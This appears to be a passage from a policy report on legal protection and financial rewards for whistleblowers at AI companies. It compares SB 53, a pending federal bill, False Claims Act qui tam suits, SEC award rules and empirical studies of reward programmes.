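The federal bill does not designate an office to receive reports about AI. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but the office is not on the law's list of recipients for protected employee reports. LawAI recommends that any federal law include a hotline or a designated office, and in 2025 it considered the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls technology exports, the natural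 choice. Members of Congress may lawfully receive reports about dangerous models, but few have staff who could evaluate them. The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models in the EU, has run an encrypted online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, though European law would probably do little to stop a California employer from retaliating.

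### Reasonable belief and the burden of proof

Whistleblowers are sometimes wrong, and a law that protected only those who turned out to be right would deter many from reporting. Most statutes therefore protect employees who reasonably believed their reports when they made them. American courts usually require that the employee sincerely believed the report and that someone with the same training and experience could have believed it. SB 53 and the EU directive use similar tests. Illinois requires only a "good faith belief" that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger, which should help honest employees who lack the expertise to judge the danger.

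The reasonable-belief test works well when people in a trade broadly agree about what is dangerous. AI specialists do not, so a court would have to decide whether one tester's reading of an ambiguous result was reasonable when the company's experts read it differently. Written test protocols and thresholds would help, because an employee who can show that a model exceeded the company's own danger threshold is in a far better position than one who relies on personal judgment.

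The employee must then connect the punishment to the report. In an ordinary lawsuit, this means proving that the company acted because of the report, even though the company holds the evidence of its motives. The federal bill instead uses the burden of proof from a 2000 aviation safety law. The employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. SB 53 divides the burden in the same way. The EU directive goes a little further and presumes retaliation once the employee has shown that they made a report and suffered some harm.

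Corporate-fraud law already uses the aviation test, and one case shows that the test is strong but slow to apply. The Swiss bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a bond researcher, in 2012. He said he had reported pressure to slant his research. A jury found for him in 2017, but an appeals court set the verdict aside. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that he did not have to prove UBS had meant to retaliate. In 2025, 13 years after his dismissal, the appeals court set the verdict aside again because of the wording of a jury instruction.

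A dismissal at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive who, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had objected in the preceding weeks to the risky launch of a planned "adult mode" and had raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with these objections and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies discriminating against anyone. People outside the company cannot tell which account is right, and there may have been more than one reason for the dismissal.

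Under the aviation test, she would not need to refute OpenAI's account completely. The short interval would be evidence that her objections had contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to show clearly that it would have dismissed her anyway. It could do so if its account is true and it has good records. But she would first have to show that her objections were protected disclosures, which might be harder. A product of this kind is far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophe. California's general law would protect her if she had reasonably believed that the launch would break a law and had said so. A California rule in force since 2024 would then also help her, because it presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. The federal bill would cover her if she had reasonably believed that the company was failing to respond to a specific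 danger to public health or safety.

Employers worry that employees who expect to lose their jobs will make reports to become impossible to dismiss. The burden of proof also addresses this concern. A company should be able to meet the standard if it recorded the employee's poor work before the report, but will find it difficult if it only began writing down complaints the day after.

### Remedies

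Under the federal bill, an employee would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the department had made no final decision after 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs.

Employees may have much less time to act than the six years that Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes. The bill allows six years for a lawsuit, but an employee must first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, and the aviation law whose procedures govern that complaint allows 90 days. Someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer could be too late. Congress could settle the matter by writing a longer period into the bill.

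The hypothetical engineer in the previous section faced a 60% chance of losing $1.5 million and valued reporting for its own sake at $50,000. The federal bill offers no reward, so under the same reporting rule the engineer would report only if the average loss left after compensation were below $50,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $83,000. The remedies would therefore have to cover about 94% of the loss.

Suppose the $1.5 million consists of $500,000 in pay and $1 million in shares. Double back pay comes to $1 million. If a court also awarded the full value of the shares, the total would be $2 million, and the engineer would need at least a 71% chance of winning. An engineer who valued a clear conscience at $400,000 would need only a 42% chance. If the court awarded nothing for the shares, even a certain win would not be enough. The bill does not mention shares, so a lawyer would have to claim them as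 ordinary damages. At AI companies, shares can be worth far more than salary.

These figures leave out the law's main purpose, which is to deter companies from retaliating and so reduce the 60%. They also leave out the effect of delay. Reinstatement after several years is worth little in a field that changes every few months, and an employee may not want to return to managers who lost a case against them.

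Legal protection may do nothing for foreign researchers, because someone on the usual American work visa has at most 60 days after a dismissal to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Beri and Baker suggest offering foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to people who help in criminal investigations. None of the AI bills does this.

### Waivers and forced arbitration

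A company can try to remove all these rights by contract. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but employees do not know whether a court would protect them, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to keep them quiet. LawAI points out that a company can silence employees this way without intending to, because cautious lawyers write the broadest agreement they can and new employees sign it with the rest of their paperwork.

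The federal bill makes any waiver of its rights unenforceable. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures. But each protects only the rights it creates, and neither creates a right to speak to the public. A promise not to criticise the company in public would therefore still bind a former employee who wrote an article. Even if Congress passed the federal bill, an AI company could still offer departing staff much the same bargain OpenAI offered in 2024, provided it made an exception for reports to officials and managers.

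Many American employment contracts also require employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Arbitration is often cheaper and quicker than a trial, but it has no jury and usually leaves no public record that could alert other employees or a regulator to a problem. The federal bill would let whistleblowers go to the Labor Department and the courts despite these clauses. States cannot easily do the same, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1980s that federal arbitration law overrides state rules against such clauses. This is one of the better reasons for a federal statute even in California, where employees already have more protection than in most states.

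### Trade secrets and security

Companies' objections to these laws have mostly been about their scope. By mid-2025 Grassley's bill had met no substantial resistance from the industry. Bullock and Arnold report that even some usual opponents of AI regulation, such as the investor Martin Casado, had reacted favourably to the whistleblower rules in SB 53. A company complies by not retaliating, without having to file anything or delay a product.

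One objection to a broad law is that an employee could take a company's trade secrets, including its most valuable research, to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. Companies would have less reason to pay for research if rivals could get their secrets by hiring staff who had "reported" to them. The usual reply is to restrict who may receive a report, as the American texts do. None of them protects an employee who gives a model's code to a competitor.

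The security objection is that a report could expose dangerous information, such as a description of how a model helps with a biological weapon. Limiting reports to officials does not fully answer this objection, because governments also lose data, and a file sent to a poorly defended office could end up with a foreign intelligence service. LawAI's formal reporting office would help if its staff were used to handling sensitive technical material. The employee can also often leave out the most dangerous details. An official needs to know that a test showed a danger, who saw the result and what managers did about it, and can ask for the rest under secure conditions.

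Since 2016, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, so a company could argue that an employee who revealed a trade secret to report such a danger had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection. A judge might well reject that argument, because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but the risk could still deter employees from reporting. A sentence extending the 2016 immunity to reports of dangers would close this gap.

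### What thirty cases show about protection

Beri and Baker studied their 30 cases to help governments design a whistleblower programme for AI. They took the cases, which date from 1978 to 2020, from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower-support group in Washington. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, recording 58 facts from interviews and press reports.

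Organisations retaliated in 57% to 67% of the cases, and reporting harmed the whistleblower's career in 43% to 57%. Four people, three of whom worked for private companies, received death threats. At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. Money was among the motives in 27% of the cases, although rewards were rarely offered.

Whistleblowers have an interest in claiming noble motives, and reporters like stories about heroes. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and leaving a field blank when they were in doubt. They also cite a 2010 study in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they could expect large rewards from their lawsuits. If this holds for AI companies, the conscience term in the reporting rule is often large, and protection that falls short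 of full compensation could still persuade many people to report.

The sample is less reliable on retaliation. Even if the lists were a fair selection of whistleblowers, 30 cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to about 80%. The lists are also skewed towards famous cases, and a dismissal and a lawsuit attract more attention than a report that a manager quietly acts on, so they probably overstate how often organisations retaliate. The same skew explains why only 13% of these whistleblowers had sought anonymity, since people who stay anonymous seldom appear on lists of names.

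Beri and Baker noted when their sources mentioned colleagues who had kept silent, but they could not study reports that failed or were never made. We therefore cannot tell from their cases whether laws against retaliation reduce it. Testing this would require comparing similar employees with and without protection, and 30 cases spread over 15 industries and four decades are far too few. The argument for protection rests on how common both retaliation and the fear of it were among the people in these cases.

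The organisations in the sample also differ from AI companies. The median one had about 38,000 employees. At a frontier developer, only a dozen people may know the result of a safety test, so a company trying to find the source of a report has few people to investigate. Legal protection is more important for these employees because it is harder for them to stay anonymous.

### The bills in Congress

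Chuck Grassley's bill is before the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which he does not chair. Twenty-two groups wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill (Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if a single senator objects. That week, senators of both parties used such objections to stop bills on subjects from children's online safety to federal spending (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026).

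Grassley's attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from being fast-tracked that month. This bill may have been one of them, in which case the objection came from Grassley's own party.

The defence bill is the better chance, because Congress has to pass one. Negotiators had not finished it on 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties wanted to add limits on AI chip sales to China, and the whistleblower amendment has to compete with such additions for space. If the amendment is left out, Grassley's bill lapses when this Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to start again under Democratic majorities in both chambers. Three of the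 bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so the change of majority need not hurt it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects interest from both parties in several kinds of AI law but calls the scope and timing uncertain, since a Republican president will still have to sign them.

The Great American AI Act could reduce legal protection for whistleblowers as well as add to it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft in June 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and accept audits twice a year, and for three years it would override state laws on how companies develop AI models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by September the two representatives had split most of it into 11 bills, none of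 which had reached the House floor. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was rewriting in November to override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

Trahan's office has said that the original draft would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is unclear whether this would include SB 53's rules for employees, which are in California's labour code. Those rules apply only to AI developers, so they would be easier to override than a general law such as section 1102.5. If Congress overrode them without passing something like Grassley's bill, engineers in California would again be protected only when they reported a breach of law.

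## How rewards for information are designed

Protection against retaliation can at best put whistleblowers back where they were before they reported, while a reward can leave them better off. The United States pays rewards in two main ways. Under the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against defrauding the federal government, the whistleblower sues the wrongdoer. Under the SEC's programme, which Congress created in 2010, the whistleblower sends in a tip and the agency decides what to do with it. In both cases the reward is a share of the sanction, so whistleblowers receive nothing unless someone has broken a law and paid money as a result.

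### Suing on the government's behalf

The case against the cyclist Lance Armstrong shows how a qui tam suit works. The US Postal Service had sponsored his team under contracts that ruled out doping. In June 2010 Floyd Landis, a former teammate who had also doped, sued Armstrong and others in the government's name, alleging that they had taken the sponsorship money while lying about drugs.

A relator such as Landis files the complaint under seal, hidden from the public and the defendant. The Act (U.S. Code, *Title 31—Money and Finance*) also requires the relator to give the government substantially all the important evidence. The government must then investigate, according to the Department of Justice's *FCA Primer* (2011). The seal lasts 60 days, but judges routinely extend it, and Landis waited more than two and a half years. Kwok (2011), in *The Price of Private Enforcement Under the False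 Claims Act*, found that the median case stayed sealed for 437 days.

The government next decides whether to join the case. If it joins, it runs the litigation, and the relator receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the case succeeds. If it declines, the relator can continue alone and receives 25% to 30% after a win. In both situations, a losing defendant pays the relator's reasonable legal fees. Whether or not it joins, the government can settle or dismiss the case over the relator's objections, after a hearing, and the relator cannot drop the case unless the court and the attorney general consent. Defendants have argued that the Constitution does not allow private people to sue in this way.

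The sums can be large because the Act makes defendants pay up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. They are also hard to predict. The Justice Department joined Landis's suit in February 2013 and sought nearly $100 million. It settled in 2018 for $5 million, of which Landis received $1.1 million, or 22%.

The Act limits who can collect a reward and how much they get. Once a relator has sued, nobody except the government can bring another suit on the same facts, so an insider who waits may lose the reward to a colleague. Courts normally dismiss suits that repeat public allegations, unless the relator was an original source of the information. A relator whose case rests mainly on other people's public disclosures gets at most 10%. A judge can also reduce the share of a relator who planned and started the fraud, and a relator convicted for a part in it gets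 nothing.

### Sending a tip to the SEC

An SEC whistleblower doesn't have to sue anyone and can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. The whistleblower must volunteer "original information", meaning facts or analysis of their own, before the SEC asks for it. If the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC must pay the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. The payments come from a fund that held about $319 million in September 2025. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the fund's money comes entirely from sanctions paid by lawbreakers.

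The fund does not guarantee payment. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved the staff a great deal of time. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing because it had not yet collected anything from the wrongdoer.

The SEC sets the percentage using criteria in federal regulations (eCFR, *Criteria for determining amount of award*). It can raise an award if the information is important, the whistleblower helps extensively or the misconduct seriously endangers investors. It can also raise an award if the whistleblower suffered hardship or first reported through the company's own channels, though it does not require internal reporting. Whistleblowers may receive less if they took part in the wrongdoing, delayed reporting without good reason or obstructed the company's internal investigation. In the 2025 financial year the SEC reduced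 eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it.

When a reward is a share of the sanction, an employee who waits to report a fraud can expect a larger payment, because a fraud usually costs more the longer it runs. The penalty for delay counters this incentive. The False Claims Act has no similar rule, although the risk that a colleague will sue first discourages waiting.

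Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the maximum award, 30% of the sanctions, when this comes to $5 million or less. This covers sanctions of up to about $16.7 million. The presumption does not apply to culpable whistleblowers or, normally, to those who delayed reporting. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, proposed a similar rule in June 2026, according to Cohen Milstein's *CFTC Proposes Amendments to Whistleblower Award Determinations* (2026). For larger awards, the SEC may consider the dollar amount only to increase the award.

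A whistleblower whom the SEC ignores cannot take over the case, as a relator can, but courts do review some of the agency's award decisions. In May 2026, a federal appeals court told the SEC to reconsider its denial of an award to an anonymous man whose information had led to a successful case, because the agency had not adequately explained the denial (Corso, 2026, *DC Circ. Says SEC Whistleblower Denial Doesn't Pass Muster*).

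### Lawsuits as a filter for weak claims

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 financial year, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before, over half of that year's total. The Commission can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025. But that rule concerns claims for money after a successful case, so it does little to stop someone from sending thousands of useless tips.

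AI may make this worse, since anyone can now produce a plausible complaint in minutes. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that lawyers for whistleblowers say AI is already causing a surge of tips, though they expect some good cases to come of it. The SEC's total, about 26,000 tips in the 2026 financial year according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026), does not show a surge.

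The law professors Casey and Niblett argued in *Noise Reduction* (2014) that lawsuits sort good information from bad better than tips do. In their example, 1,000 firms each hold a $20 million government contract, and 100 of them could gain $6 million by cheating. Any cheat who is caught pays $20 million, but investigators can afford to examine only 50 firms. If they choose at random, a cheat has a 5% chance of being caught. The expected penalty is therefore $1 million, less than the $6 million gain, so cheating is worthwhile.

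Tips help only if they are accurate. Suppose investigators receive 100 correct tips and 400 mistaken ones and cannot tell them apart. They will catch about ten of the 100 cheats, so a cheat's average loss rises to only $2 million. (Casey and Niblett give $4 million, but they use the share of investigations that succeed instead of the share of cheats caught.) Now suppose tips come only from insiders with proof, at half of the cheating firms. Investigators can check all 50 tips, so a cheat loses $10 million on average. That is more than it gains, so firms stop cheating.

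The size of the reward determines who comes forward. Under the reporting rule, leaving conscience aside, employees report only if the average reward exceeds the average cost to them, which Casey and Niblett put at $250,000. An insider with proof is certain to succeed, so they need more than 1.25% of the $20 million. An employee who has only heard a rumour has a 10% chance of success, so they need more than 12.5%. A share between these figures attracts only good information, and a higher one also attracts rumours. A flat payment of $250,000 for every tip, correct or not, would attract everybody.

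In this example, even the False Claims Act's minimum of 15% is too high, and so is most of the SEC's range of 10% to 30%. Casey and Niblett propose making failure expensive, as a lawsuit does. If losing cost a relator another $500,000, an employee with a rumour would need a 35% share to come forward, which is more than the False Claims Act allows, while the insider with proof would still need only 1.25%.

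They also point out that by September 2009 the government had won or settled 95% of the suits it joined, while relators had succeeded in only about 6% of those it declined. This may show that the Justice Department is a good judge of cases, but Casey and Niblett concede that it may just be good at litigation. A defendant is also more likely to settle when the government is on the other side.

Losing costs a relator less in practice than in the model. A court can make a relator pay the defendant's legal fees only when the government has declined the case and the claim was clearly frivolous or meant to harass. Kwok notes that relators typically hire lawyers who charge nothing if the case fails. Those lawyers therefore do much of the filtering of weak cases, since they have to decide which ones are worth their time.

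David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, doubts that a lawsuit is necessary for this. In *Whither Whistleblowing* (2014), he observes that lawyers who bring qui tam suits quickly began handling SEC tips as well, and that an agency could fine people for frivolous tips. Casey and Niblett warn that the agency might be tempted to collect fines instead of investigating. An independent judge would have to review each fine, and the programme would begin to resemble a lawsuit anyway.

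### The price of a high share

Raising the relator's share brings in more cases but also costs the government more on every case it would have received anyway. Kwok argues that a government interested only in recovering money should stop raising the share when the added cost outweighs the gain from new cases. A government that also wants to deter fraud should raise it further, though this will look wasteful to critics because they can count the money paid out but not the frauds prevented.

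Kwok used a tax change to test how relators respond to larger rewards. Before October 2004, many of them owed tax on the part of the reward that went to their lawyers. He estimated that ending this tax raised what a typical affected relator kept by about 23%. Afterwards, cases under $440,000 made up a larger share of the total. The median successful case fell from about $2.1 million for those filed two years before the change to about $580,000 for those filed two years after. He concluded that the 15% minimum reward was probably enough for large frauds and that a higher one might bring in more small cases.

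This is thin evidence. Kwok's data included 105 successful cases from before the change and 54 from after it, and ended in July 2009, when many later cases were still sealed. If large cases stay sealed longer, the median would have fallen even if relators had ignored the tax change. The change also mainly helped relators with large rewards, so Kwok had expected it to encourage large cases.

Casey and Niblett warn against raising rewards in general, but their example gives a better reason to pay a higher share in small cases. Retaliation costs an employee about the same whether the fraud is large or small. The insider who needed $250,000, or 1.25% of $20 million, would need 25% of $1 million and over 60% of $400,000. The ideal share would therefore fall as the sanction rose. The SEC's presumption of 30% for smaller awards is a step in that direction.

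### Where rewards fit

Lawmakers have mostly limited these rewards to fraud, despite proposals to extend them to pollution, workplace safety and civil rights. Engstrom thinks extending them is sometimes a mistake, and that the decision should depend on two features of the field.

Engstrom first considers whether the harm falls on a few identifiable people, as in a factory accident, or is spread thinly across the public, as in tax fraud. Employees who see colleagues in danger often report it for moral reasons. A payment, particularly a small one, could weaken that motive. He cites experiments by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel in which people who thought the misconduct minor reported it less often when offered a low reward than when offered none. Few people feel strongly about tax fraud, so employees may need a large reward to report it.

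The choice between paid tips and private suits also depends on how precise the law is. Relators earn money by winning cases, so they have a reason to stretch vague rules, and over time their suits can extend the law beyond what legislators intended. Precise rules leave less room for this. Engstrom would therefore turn the False Claims Act, which broadly bans "false or fraudulent" claims, into a programme of paid tips, and allow private suits over tax, where the rules are more detailed.

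Supporters of qui tam reply that private suits are valuable when an agency is captured. But the Justice Department can dismiss these suits, so Engstrom suspects that the suits may only move capture to a different stage. He sees more value in their filling gaps left by officials who prefer famous cases and easy wins. Casey and Niblett also doubt the capture argument, because it would apply equally to everything else agencies do.

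AI safety does not fit neatly into Engstrom's scheme. A model that helps criminals could hurt strangers anywhere, but the danger is physical, and many employees feel strongly about it. Most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers also acted partly for moral reasons. This seems to favour protection over payment, but AI employees can lose so much through retaliation that the case is less clear. Engstrom notes that senior people usually have the best information and may care more about anonymity than a bigger reward, which is probably true of AI researchers too.

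Legal duties on AI companies also vary in how definite they are. It is much clearer whether a company published its safety plan on time than whether it misled the public about a catastrophic risk. Engstrom's reasoning would allow private suits over a missed publication deadline but only paid tips over misleading the public.

### A reward under California's AI law

California's SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If the state added a reward of 30% of the penalty, an employee could receive at most $300,000 for one violation. If it also copied the SEC's requirement that sanctions exceed $1 million, a single violation would never qualify for a reward.

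A reasonable test of a reward is whether it would match a loss of $2 million, roughly what Kokotajlo risked. The table shows how large a sanction would have to be for the average reward to do so.

| Chance that the report leads to a sanction | Sanction needed at a 30% share | Violations of SB 53 at the maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.7 million | 7 |
| 50% | $13.3 million | 14 |
| 30% | $22.2 million | 23 |
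| 10% | $66.7 million | 67 |

At the SEC's minimum share of 10%, every sanction in the table would have to be three times as large. Some employees would need a smaller sanction than the table suggests. If the chance of losing the shares were 60%, the average loss would be $1.2 million, and at a 30% chance of success the sanction would need to be about $13.3 million. An employee with strong moral reasons to report would need an even smaller one. But most people would want the average reward to exceed the average loss, because the reward is uncertain and slow to arrive.

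How a court counts violations could matter more than the percentage. Suppose a company falsifies one test and repeats the result in ten documents. The employee could get at most $300,000 if the court counts one violation, or $3 million if it counts ten.

Rewards set as a share of the sanction also pay least for the most useful reports. If an engineer warns the authorities in time to prevent a dangerous release, there may be only a small breach to punish, or none, whereas an engineer who reports after a disaster could receive a share of an enormous penalty. The SEC can raise the percentage when a report prevented harm, but the engineer still receives nothing if there is no penalty.

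The False Claims Act may already offer whistleblowers more than SB 53 would. Suppose a company sold a federal agency a $20 million AI system after falsifying a safety test that the contract required. If a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, triple damages would be $60 million, and a whistleblower with a 15% share would receive $9 million. With a 30% chance of success, the expected reward would be $2.7 million. A court might well find a much smaller loss if the system mostly worked, and the Act would not help an employee whose company had deceived only its private customers. If the company had also misled its investors, that employee could in some cases go to the SEC.

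A legislature that wants to pay AI whistleblowers a share of the sanction therefore first has to make the dangerous conduct illegal and attach a penalty of tens of millions of dollars or more, which the authorities must be able to collect. The EU has done much of this. Its AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million, and even a 10% reward would be $30 million. But the EU's whistleblower directive does not provide for rewards.

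### Other ways to pay

A new programme can offer large rewards even with small fines per violation when a fine applies for every person affected. AB 2021, a California bill, proposed paying whistleblowers 15% to 33% of the fines in privacy cases. The state's privacy law sets ordinary fines at about $2,500 per violation, so a company that unlawfully sold the records of 10,000 people could face $25 million in fines. The lowest reward would then be $3.75 million, much more than a fine capped at $1 million for a whole falsified test could support.

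The Justice Department's antitrust programme, which began in July 2025, offers whistleblowers 15% to 30% of criminal fines of at least $1 million for price-fixing and similar crimes. The crime must affect the Postal Service, because the programme relies on that agency's older power to pay for information. An AI programme that borrowed an existing agency's powers could end up with a similarly arbitrary scope.

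A fixed prize, such as Brin's $1 million "Henchman's Prize", would separate the reward from the sanction. Casey and Niblett's objection to flat payments applies only if the government pays for every tip, because a prize that depends on proof can filter claims as well as a percentage does. In their example, any prize between $250,000 and $2.5 million would attract insiders with proof and nobody with just a rumour.

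An AI company employee with $2 million at stake and a 30% chance of proving the danger would need a prize of about $6.7 million to justify coming forward. A colleague with a 10% chance would need $20 million, so a $10 million prize would attract only the first. A prize could also reward a warning about a danger that broke no law. But someone other than a court would have to decide whether the danger was real. AI specialists often disagree about that, and the companies would have a strong incentive to influence whoever decided. Legislators would also need a source of money, such as a levy on developers.

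Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed fine-insured bounties, a system in which people carry insurance against the fines they might incur, and the fines pay a bounty to whoever proves the offence. A whistleblower would then be paid even if the wrongdoer had no money, unlike in the SEC case. Insurers would also have a reason to watch their customers and charge the risky ones more.

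Large bounties are especially effective at exposing secrets that many people share. Suppose that n employees know about a falsified test, and that the first to report it would gain B after all costs. To keep them all quiet, managers must offer each at least B, so secrecy costs at least n × B, while the bounty is paid only once. If twelve people know and each could gain $2 million, silence costs at least $24 million. Even then, managers cannot be sure that everyone will stay quiet, because someone who has taken the money can still report later and use the payment as extra evidence.

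Even a modest temptation to report adds up when several people know. If twelve colleagues each have an independent 10% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, compared with 27% for three colleagues. Colleagues' decisions are not really independent, since they have friends and loyalties in common and own company stock that would lose value after a scandal. A company could also respond by telling fewer people about its tests, but then fewer people could notice mistakes.

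Bounties of this size would also tempt people to invent evidence or to encourage an offence in order to report it, so courts would need to punish false accusers severely. No insurer could cover the full cost of an AI catastrophe. The insurance would add little for the largest AI companies, which could easily pay a $22 million fine, and the size of the fine would matter much more.

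## What reward programmes have achieved

American reward programmes have recovered tens of billions of dollars and paid whistleblowers billions. These sums are easier to count than the frauds that would have stayed hidden without the rewards, or the companies that behaved better because of them. Economists have tried to estimate both effects by comparing industries, regions and periods in which the rewards differed.

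### Sums recovered and paid

In the financial year that ended in September 2025, settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion, the highest total for any year. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, over $5.3 billion of this came from qui tam suits, which whistleblowers file on the government's behalf. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, up from 980 the year before. Recoveries since 1986, when Congress strengthened the Act, now exceed $85 billion.

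Some of the 2025 money may never reach the government. The Anti-Fraud Coalition, which supports whistleblowers' lawyers, notes in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that the total includes large judgments on appeal. One of them, $1.6 billion against the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Janssen, is nearly a quarter of the total.

By contrast, the average SEC whistleblower award fell to a historic low in fiscal year 2026, according to Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

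| Financial year | Total awards | People | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026, to 10 August | $88 million | 25 | $3.5 million |

The typical award fell in 2026, but the average rose, contrary to the article's title. Three people received nearly 90% of the money, and 14 of the 25 recipients got less than $500,000 each. Wang wrote the article for an advocacy site that favours large awards.

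Annual award totals are a poor measure of success, because a single large case can dominate a year and awards come long after the tips behind them. In 2025 the SEC paid out $170 million, almost three times what it awarded, because it was still paying awards it had decided on earlier. It also turned down 275 people that year. The number of tips is an even poorer measure, since two people sent nearly half of them.

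### Whether money brings out more frauds

Rewards under the False Claims Act are available only when someone has cheated the government, so they matter most in industries that sell to it. Dyck and colleagues used this difference between industries to test whether money persuades employees to expose fraud. In the 2009 version of their study, they collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and read roughly 800 news articles on each to work out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they allowed for how heavily the state regulated each industry and how many layers of management its companies had.

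Health care may differ in other ways, such as the professional duties of doctors and nurses, and the whole sample contained only 27 employee whistleblowers. The study also allows a rough comparison between rewards and legal protection alone. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection without rewards, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. The share of frauds exposed by auditors, who also had new responsibilities after 2002, rose from 6% to 24%. The data ended in 2004, perhaps before employees had come to trust the new law.

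Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, came closer to a real experiment. They studied 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012 and three appeals-court rulings that each made such suits more valuable in one region. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in cases it had declined to join. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let whistleblowers recover more than they had first claimed. In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss. Each ruling bound only the lower courts in its region, so courts elsewhere could serve as a comparison.

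After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9% more suits than expected from the comparison. The Justice Department investigated each suit for 36.5% longer on average, the share it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. The rise in the share joined is evidence that most of the extra suits were not worthless, since worthless suits should have lowered it. The longer investigations could simply mean that the department was busier.

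Two checks support this reading. The number of suits in other courts did not fall, so relators had not merely moved their cases to the generous regions. The rulings also had much less effect on suits that the department brought on its own, so its lawyers had not just become more eager to sue in those regions.

But the effect is small. The average court received about three qui tam suits a year, so a 6.9% increase amounts to one more suit every five years. The rulings also raised rewards that already existed, so they are weaker evidence about what would happen if a legislature introduced rewards in a field that had none.

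Reports from insiders also seem to be associated with heavier punishment. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared cases of false accounting with and without a whistleblower's involvement. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their executives paid larger penalties, guilty executives went to prison for longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

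An earlier draft gave the size of these differences across more than 1,000 cases between 1978 and 2012, 145 of which involved a whistleblower. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, a whistleblower's involvement added an average of $77 million to a company's penalties and 22 months to prison sentences. Compliance Week's *Whistleblowers are even more costly than you thought* put the increase in penalties at 30%.

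Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward when the wrongdoing is worse, which would produce the same pattern even if their evidence added nothing. Most of these cases also predate the SEC's rewards. The study is therefore better evidence that inside information is valuable than that paying for it works.

### What happens to the people who report

Only 17 of the employee whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' sample gave their names, and 82% of them said that their employer had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dey and colleagues traced up to 1,168 relators through court files, career profiles and public records, and found milder consequences.

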